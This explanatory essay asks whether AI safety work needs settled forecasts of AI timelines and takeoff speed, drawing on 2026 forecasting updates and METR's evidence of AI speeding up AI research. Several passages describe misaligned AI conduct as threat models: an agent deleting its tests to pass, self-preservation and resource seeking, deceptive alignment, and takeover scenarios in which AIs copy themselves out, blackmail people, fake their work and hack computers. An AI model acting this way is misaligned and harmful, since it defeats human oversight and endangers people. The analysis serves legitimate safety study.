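# Does AI safety work require settling takeoff speed and AI timelines first?

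## What are takeoff speed and AI timelines, and what would settling them first mean?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially harm that its developers neither intend nor know how to stop. Much of the field concerns systems more capable than today's, so its debates rely on forecasts. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI might reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Informed people disagree about both, sometimes by decades. Some think most safety work makes little sense until the disagreement narrows, while others think the work is urgent on almost any forecast.

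### The basic terms

A useful AI timeline names a milestone and gives the probability of reaching it by different years. For example, Eli Lifland, a forecaster in the group behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to replace an AI project's whole coding staff by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The group has since updated its figures.

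AI timelines can differ widely depending on the milestone they use. Many refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed meaning. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use it to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, so two people could give dates 69 years apart without disagreeing about the technology.

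Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Lifland gave a 30% chance that less than a year would pass between the automated coder and superintelligence, and a 60% chance that less than three years would.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. For example, a model might find a way to train models with less compute, and its successor might use the compute saved to find another. Progress can speed up or slow down once this loop begins. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months), any number of doublings fits within two years, and only an outside limit stops the growth. If each takes 50% longer than the one before (12,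 18, 27 months), progress slows even though AI is doing all the research. The AI Futures Project's simulations include both kinds of outcome. In some, superintelligence follows within months of AI that can fully automate AI research. In others, the loop stalls, and further progress has to wait for more computing hardware.

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a Situational Awareness essay that predicts one, describes automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in less than a year.

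Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, so that batteries improve as much in five years as they otherwise would in ten. This does not require explosive progress, though some forecasters expect far more than a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI forecasts for years, saw a good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers (80,000 Hours podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan ...*, 2026).

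A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. That is a nuisance, but OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* warns that a misaligned superintelligence could cause grievous harm to the world.

### Where the ideas came from

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later notion of a technological "singularity" to this passage.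 Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that retellings often drop.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog they shared about how fast AI takeoff would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection and the human brain had stayed almost fixed while producing ever better organisms and tools, whereas an AI able to rewrite itself would have no such fixed part. He compared it to a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow is pushed at constant speed, the distance it covers grows linearly, but if its speed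 is proportional to the distance already covered, that distance grows exponentially. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to go "foom", meaning an intelligence explosion in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson replied that Douglas Engelbart's team, which first showed the computer mouse to the public in 1968, had also used its own computer tools to build better ones. The team did not take over the world, Hanson argued, because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to Hanson's summary on his blog Overcoming Bias, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Hanson still found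 it plausible that machines would eventually surpass people at nearly every mental task, but he still could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could take over within weeks.

### Early or late, fast or slow

Later writers have not kept Bostrom's boundaries between slow and fast takeoff, and the word "slow" now misleads newcomers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In 2014, Hanson estimated that the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years, so even a takeoff that is slow by this test would be an upheaval. In *What a compute-centric framework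 says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson uses an earlier starting point, measuring the time AI needs to get from being able to take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to take over all of them.

Speed is also different from smoothness. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that capability can rise very fast along a steep curve without a sudden jump.

AI timelines and takeoff speed can vary independently, and an early, slow takeoff is not obviously safer than a late, fast one, or the reverse. If AI matches human researchers in 2028 and takes ten more years to get far beyond them, people have little time to prepare, but they then have a decade to study human-level systems directly and correct what goes wrong. If AI doesn't match human researchers until 2050 but leaves them far behind within six months, people have more than twenty years to prepare. They would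 spend all of that time working on weaker systems, though, and then have only those six months to notice their mistakes.

Real disagreements often look like this. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, and then sketches three sequels:

- On the fast view, AI improves its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman, within months. It then needs only months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.
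- On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical side of its own production, such as making the hardware it runs on, before the loop takes hold. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
- On the view she ascribes to most sceptics, research goes modestly faster or merely keeps its old pace, and no takeoff follows.

Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI have come to accept very short timelines to something they call AGI, and that they disagree with more worried people mainly about what will happen after that.

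Many people nevertheless expect the timing of takeoff to be correlated with its speed, though they disagree about the direction. Cotra thinks a slower takeoff would probably start later. The AI Futures Project's model shows why, because in it the amount by which AI speeds up AI research affects both how soon human-level systems arrive and how quickly AI improves after that. If AI labour adds little to research, both stages take longer.

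Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the reverse. In a note to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he writes that shorter timelines seem more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because there is less "compute overhang", meaning available computing power that developers have not yet used to train AI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of a ban on large training runs. Hardware would pile up during the ban, and capability could then leap when somebody used it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also links short timelines with slow takeoff, but for a different reason. If AI already accelerates research well before it reaches human level, its capability rises more smoothly and reaches that level sooner.

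These positions conflict less than they appear to. Cotra's correlation comes from uncertainty about how hard AI research is: if it is easy, AI arrives early and takeoff is fast. The argument from smooth acceleration holds the difficulty fixed, and the overhang argument is about how a delay changes the amount of unused hardware. Whether an early arrival suggests a faster or slower takeoff therefore depends on why AI arrived early.

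### Forecasting questions and safety questions

Forecasters ask when AI will reach human level and how fast it will improve from there. Safety researchers mostly ask whether a system will do what its developers intend, how anyone would know, and what happens if it does not.

The developers of the coding agent that might delete its tests can run it in a sealed environment, read the record of what it did, check whether it behaves differently when nobody appears to be watching, and block its access to the test files. They can do all of this without knowing when AGI will arrive. Forecasts of timelines and takeoff speed matter most for what happens after a failure, because the damage depends on how capable the system is and how long people have to put things right. *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly discusses the harm from a misaligned superintelligence before turning to takeoff speed. It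 treats AGI that speeds up its own progress as a special case, and judges that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe.

Hanson credited Bostrom's book with thoughtful analysis of what an intelligence explosion, or "foom", would lead to and how policy might respond, but complained that Bostrom gave no argument for expecting one. A researcher can work out how to control an AI during an intelligence explosion without knowing whether one will happen, but whether that is a good use of the researcher's time depends partly on how likely one is.

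### Three meanings of "first"

The demand to settle the forecasts first can mean that safety work needs a forecast

- (a) to justify doing any of it now;
- (b) to choose which work to do;
- (c) to decide when to do it and how much money to put in.

Hanson comes close to claim (a) in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, where it is the prospect of foom soon that would give people not directly involved in building AI more reason to worry about control today. Sarma and colleagues lean the other way. They observe that defence planners argue about the probability of particular crises but do not wait for agreement before preparing responses. Such planning still requires some forecasting, since somebody has to judge that a crisis is plausible and grave enough to plan for. But a probability that is clearly not negligible may be enough, without a predicted date.

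Claim (b) needs more information. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, starts from the premise that different strategies make sense under short and long timelines. The clearest reason is lead time, which is how long a piece of safety work takes to become useful. If AGI is three years away, a monitoring tool that takes one year to build can help, but a training programme that produces its first researchers after six years cannot.

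For claim (c), leverage matters as well as the probability of a date. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true, and Forethought weighs the two together. A funder might think AGI within five years unlikely and still spend heavily on that possibility, because a small field could make an unusually large difference in that case. The same funder might save the money if it would do more good later.

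Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. For example, a foundation that puts a 10% chance on AGI within five years may find that enough to justify some safety work, and so reject (a) as a reason to wait. Its choice between the monitoring tool and the training programme may still depend on the date, as in (b), and so may its yearly budget, as in (c). Even then, it can work with the forecast it has, since a wide spread of probabilities is still a forecast. Waiting for a better one helps only if the spread is likely to narrow before the foundation has to decide, and if the narrower spread could change its choice.

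## Can the forecasts be settled before decisions are due?

Forecasters got a lot of new evidence in 2026, and many now expect very capable AI much sooner than they did a year ago. They still disagree about how soon, and they disagree even more about what would happen next.

### Where the forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones:

- the automated coder, which can replace an AI company's whole coding staff
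- a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that the company would rather have, with no human researchers at all, than the best human research team in the world with no AI
- expert-beating AI (the project's own term is "top-expert-dominating AI"), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The project has also estimated takeoff speed, putting the gap between the automated coder and expert-beating AI at about 18 months, but its simulations vary widely around that figure.

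Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a slow takeoff, gave a more alarming warning the same month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, summarises it as a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, retells the scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents inside an AI company gains control of the company, copies itself out, spreads through the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the US government. Christiano called this plausible within a year, which is weaker than calling it likely, and Häggström adds that he stressed how uncertain the timing is.

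In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation Patel hosted in late November, two well-informed people give very different forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years above 50%, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at 10–20%. Both are forecasting AI that is more competent than any human expert, reached through AI improving AI.

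Erdil doubts that AI progress can feed on itself through software alone. In a software-only explosion, a company would have a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Better AI would have to find ways to get much more research out of the same chips, and the resulting AI would have to do so again, many times over, before the gains ran out. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this high credence, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot after that, and thinks this would remove present weaknesses, such as the large amount of data that models need in order to learn.

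### How fast a forecaster can move

Kokotajlo's forecasts changed considerably during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. His median for expert-beating AI was 2030 at that time. By November, he expected superintelligence in 2027.

The forecasts did not move steadily between those dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Twelve weeks later, the group judged that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive version, the group's August model had given that less than a 4% chance. Someone waiting for the forecasts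 to settle could easily have concluded in August that they had settled.

Some of the change in forecasts may be due more to forecasters reacting late than to new facts. Mowshowitz complains that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when they first heard Anthropic and OpenAI describe their internal pace.

Most revisions across the field have been towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power, although individual forecasters sometimes moved their dates later. In surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023.

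This suggests that the older forecasts gave dates that were too late, but it does not prove it. According to the same review, the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are already known, so nobody can yet check which methods are reliable. The shift is even weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone does not predict how fast it will improve afterward.

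### Is the feedback loop already running?

The evidence that changed so many forecasters' minds in November came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

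If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole speed-up. For example, if software used to supply half of all growth, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double.
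2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from the compute they use for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by the square of the software speed-up. A software speed-up of 2–3 times therefore needs 4–9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough figure for today is a factor of ten.

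Anthropic's staff report a factor of about twelve, which fits surprisingly well. Cotra adds that a simple extrapolation with compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year.

However, the result depends heavily on the starting number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Starting from 1.4, and again assuming that software used to supply half of all growth, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast as before, and labour only has to roughly triple. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

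Anthropic's speedup could also have come from training models to reason at length before answering, which AI companies began doing in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled at that time, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's pace did not double until late 2025, but it may have got the same one-off gain later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* makes this more plausible. It found acceleration on three of four measures, and the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another, two to three times less steep, for other models. A gain of this kind raises the speed of progress once, whereas in a feedback loop the speed keeps rising.

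The plotted points are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the points also fit well with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. That would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's.

OpenAI's data raise the same problem. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss record since GPT-3.5. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to that record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

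According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% to about 47% between the two models. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months if the new rate lasts, but more than three years at the old one.

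It may not. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem around March 2026. The company could then apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that had grown in the meantime. On this account, the steep line shows a company catching up and should flatten once the backlog is gone. gw offers this only as the default explanation until a better one is found.

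Broader measures of capability have not broken from their trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a short note in which METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output when they work on a problem. A model could then be much better at predicting text but gain less than expected from thinking for longer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes the related limit that the measure leaves out everything a model learns in the second stage of training, where developers teach it to solve science problems and write code.

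Google DeepMind gave two different impressions of its AI progress within two months. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

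The two statements can both be true. AI can do a lot of useful work in a lab while progress stays on its old trend, if each new advance is harder to find than the last. Kavukcuoglu was also using the term loosely. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own. The October figures deserve more weight because they were measured, while the November remark came from an interview, but the figures mostly describe the period before the lab released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

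Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centred takeoff model, draws a firmer conclusion from this evidence about timelines than about takeoff. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), he takes it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. An explosion depends on a loop with three links: better AI must supply more research labour, more labour must produce more research even when compute for experiments is limited, and more research must produce better AI. Anthropic's speed-up suggests that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought, but it is weaker evidence about the second. Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. It does not test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several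 times today's pace. This is largely why Erdil's doubt still stands after the November evidence.

### Why people with the same evidence still disagree

Part of the disagreement is about words. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean when they talk about timelines:

1. AI with some particular set of capabilities exists.
2. AI has some particular effect in the physical world.
3. Human decisions can no longer change the outcome.
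4. AI has taken over AI research, and humans are functionally out of the loop.
5. AI has visibly taken control.
6. Everyone is dead.

Christiano's warning of 6–12 months is about the fifth item or something close to it. The superhuman AI researcher falls under the fourth, and Erdil's 2040 date under the first. The gaps between these dates are therefore a poor measure of how much the forecasters disagree.

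Much smaller differences can change survey answers. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a question can shift the median by ten to fifteen years even when the milestone stays the same. The median for machines that outperform people at every task moved about as much between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, by 13 years. But clearer definitions would not remove the disagreement. The same review found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

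Readers also tend to treat a median as a date. The full title of the AI Futures Project's November update states that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", but the update puts the chance of expert-beating AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%, so a later arrival is about as likely as not. Taken alone, Erdil's date of 2040 misleads in the other direction, because he also sees up to a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within three years. Toby Ord's distribution is so broad that a single date would leave out most of what he believes.

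Forecasts based on exponential growth are also sensitive to their assumptions. Forecasters often extrapolate the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every few months. In the spring, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If the automated coder is eight doublings away, that change brings it forward by a year, from 44 months to 32. He also cut his estimate of the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one, which removes about one and a half doublings, or another six months. Both changes were reasonable judgements about noisy data. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

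The November update shows the same sensitivity. Its simpler methods give dates for the superhuman AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's full model, when restricted to simulations that match the observed speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. All of these methods start from largely the same evidence. Mowshowitz, who accepts most of that evidence, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He warns that a plan that fails if AI takes longer is as bad as one that assumes there is plenty of time.

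### Would the answer come in time?

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, does not expect people to resolve many basic questions about AI "until it's too late to change course." In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, a figure he presents as a sign of how many of these questions remain open. He expects the outcome to be settled in the next two to ten years.

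Yudkowsky made an earlier version of this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Most people who were alone reported it, but people in groups often sat still, each taking the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no such signal for AGI. He argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. His example was Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later.

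The events of 2026 partly contradict Yudkowsky, because they came much closer to an alarm than he predicted. Anthropic had defined dramatic acceleration in advance as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. An outside evaluator then looked for it inside the company while humans were still doing much of the work, and prominent forecasters revised their forecasts within a week.

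But people disagreed about whether it had gone off. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. The news also came late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so the delay did little harm this time. But a delay of 16 weeks would take up about a fifth of an 18-month takeoff.

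Takeoff speed is harder to learn in advance than the date of automated research. The best test of a software-only explosion is whether progress keeps accelerating, with compute held fixed, after AI has taken over the research, and by then the takeoff has begun. If the 18-month estimate is right, and observers need six months of data after the automated coder arrives to be sure that progress is compounding, they have a year left. That is just enough time to build a monitoring tool that takes a year, but not to finish a longer project. Irving's claim is therefore convincing for takeoff speed, but less so for timelines, where one good investigation changed many forecasts before the event.

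Some evidence could still narrow the range sooner. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, its capability score should keep rising at the new slope, whereas a feedback loop should make the slope steeper again during 2027. If gw is right about OpenAI, its loss should fall more slowly once the spare compute is in use. These predictions differ enough to test, but the data are noisy. METR's estimate from a year of scores had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and if the AI Futures Project is right, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive at about the time another year of scores became available.

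More data from inside the companies would help settle the forecasts sooner. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements to training methods pay off only in very large training runs. In his invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. If much of the measured progress comes from such improvements, it would slow down if compute stopped growing. How much this matters depends on how the companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show it.

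Sarma and colleagues also want AI companies to track, in a standard format, how much AI speeds up their own research, which they consider the most relevant early indicator of a rapid rise in capability. They suggest that planners revisit their assumptions of a long timeline when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when it has largely automated more than half of AI research. Sharing such figures also informs competitors, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the redactions in METR's report. OpenAI considered the same drawback but published its loss record anyway, and Anthropic responded by publishing its own. Meanwhile, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

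## Would powerful AI be dangerous without recursive self-improvement?

In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, the machine learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2015) wrote that she expected general AI to pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent catastrophe, even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. She thought an explosion relatively likely, but she was replying to some sceptics who treat it as the entire case for AI safety and see little to worry about because it sounds like science fiction to them. It matters how much of the danger depends on takeoff speed, because people may not find out how fast a takeoff is until it has started.

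### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about AI that does not improve itself has four premises:

1. Some AI systems will be able to do great harm.
2. Nobody will be able to reliably predict or check how those systems behave.
3. Competition will lead companies and governments to deploy them anyway.
4. Some of the resulting errors will be impossible to undo.

If all four premises are true of the same systems at the same time, somebody will probably make a grave and permanent mistake eventually. None of the premises is about how the systems became so capable. They could all be true even if human researchers had built the systems over thirty years without help from AI, and progress had then stopped for good.

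These premises don't establish how much harm AI could do, though. An AI that could black out a continent for a week might still be far from able to kill everyone, so evidence that AI could cause the smaller disaster is only weak evidence that it could cause the larger one.

Krakovna's article lists six dangers, and between them they support all four premises:

- Researchers, companies and governments all gain by building the most powerful AI they can as quickly as they can, and she saw no reason for them to stop at human level.
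- An AI with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and protect its goal from change, because all of these help it reach the goal.
- An AI may do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. In one experiment, a program that evolves circuit designs had the task of making an oscillator, which produces a repeating signal. It made a crude radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers.
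- Programmers cannot easily write common sense and ethics into code. A self-driving car whose only goal is to reach the airport quickly has no reason to spare pedestrians.
- An AI could understand human values perfectly without adopting them. People understand what evolution "rewarded" them for, and still eat sugar because it tastes good.
- An AI with internet access could hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, and shutting it down might then be impossible.

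The worry about common sense has held up worst, since any current chatbot can explain why a car should not run people over. But that doesn't address the next worry on the list, because an AI can describe a value without acting on it. The list also gives a better explanation of why AI might misbehave than of how it could defeat people trying to stop it.

### How much harm could human-level AI do?

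Few people dispute that AI at roughly human level could cause a large accident. Even the best-known sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accept in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The main dispute is whether AI at roughly human level could overpower humanity.

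Alex Mennen (2017) argued in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* that AI could take over before any such explosion if it were relatively good at takeover and relatively bad at AI research. A takeover becomes possible once AI is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its goals, while an explosion can start once AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI. The AI might find a weakness that no human would think of, or it might excel at another kind of engineering and build machines that outcompete people. It might also choose not to build a smarter successor because the successor might not share its goals.

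Mennen offered this only as a plausibility argument, and it is weaker now. In 2017, AI could not do AI research well, so it was reasonable to think that this skill might come late. The recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that it came early, so an intelligence explosion before any takeover now looks more likely, although a takeover could still come first.

The post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* quotes a similar suggestion from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, that an AI with a complicated, messy mind might work out nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it worked out how to improve itself. The post adds that an escaped AI might need less computing power to run many fast copies of itself than to train a smarter successor. One commenter objects that a huge number of fast, perfectly coordinated copies would already be a superintelligence, and that the first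 human-level AI might well run fifty times slower than a person. The objection is fair, because "human-level" describes the skill of one copy, while the danger also depends on how fast the copies run and how many there are.

Holden Karnofsky put a number on the copies in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He adapted figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need, and assumed that such AI arrives around 2036:

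1. Training the system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year each.

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. No copy has to be smarter than the original. The number is so large because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it.

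The result depends on that ratio. If each copy takes ten times as much computing power to run, the number falls to about 30 million. If training instead takes a thousand times less computing power, the number falls to about 300,000, which is the workforce of a very large company and no match for humanity. This argument is therefore weaker if human-level AI takes less computing power to train, unless the developer has a lot of other hardware to run copies on.

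In 2021, a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^30 operations would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's yearly output. A published critique of Karnofsky's scenario originally put the cost at more than all the wealth in the world, but a reader found an error in the division. The correction doesn't change the number of copies, but for the run to happen, computing would still have to become much cheaper or somebody would have to spend that much.

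It is also unclear what 300 million new workers would do. A company that hired a million people overnight would have to invent jobs for them and find managers. New medicines would still need trials, and new machines would still need factories. These delays matter less if the copies do research or trade on financial markets, which are among the jobs Karnofsky has in mind.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs are hostile and coordinate with one another, and leaves their motives for later. He then describes how they might avoid being switched off. They could recruit or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or fake the work their owners expected while doing something else. Once they had somewhere safe to operate, they could earn money, develop weapons and break into other computers. Keeping the number of copies small would not be a complete defence, because a single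 escaped AI could rent or hack more computers and multiply. Carl Shulman compares this to a spark in dry tinder.

So the calculation supports the claim that if human-level AIs existed in such numbers and acted together against people, people would be in serious trouble. Karnofsky thinks this justifies worry even before anyone has worked out why an AI would want to attack, since very few things could end civilisation even if they tried. Estimating how likely a takeover is would still require an account of why AIs would attack.

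### Would anyone deploy AI that they could not check?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations already do a lot of checking in the ordinary course of adopting technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is a good answer to the fear that a powerful AI will take some instruction absurdly literally.

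This answer is weaker against deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during tests and early use but does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They point out that developers have advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch deception. They may be right, but developers have not yet solved the problem, and in 2026 models from several companies broke into real companies' systems during security tests.

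Competition may push people to deploy such systems anyway. Paul Christiano describes someone who has to approve or refuse an AI's decision without understanding it. They can approve it and hope for the best, or refuse and give up whatever it would have gained. If a rival approves, the cautious company falls behind. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They expect a rule that humans must approve every AI action to fail in most settings, because the humans would approve actions without properly checking them or less careful competitors would win.

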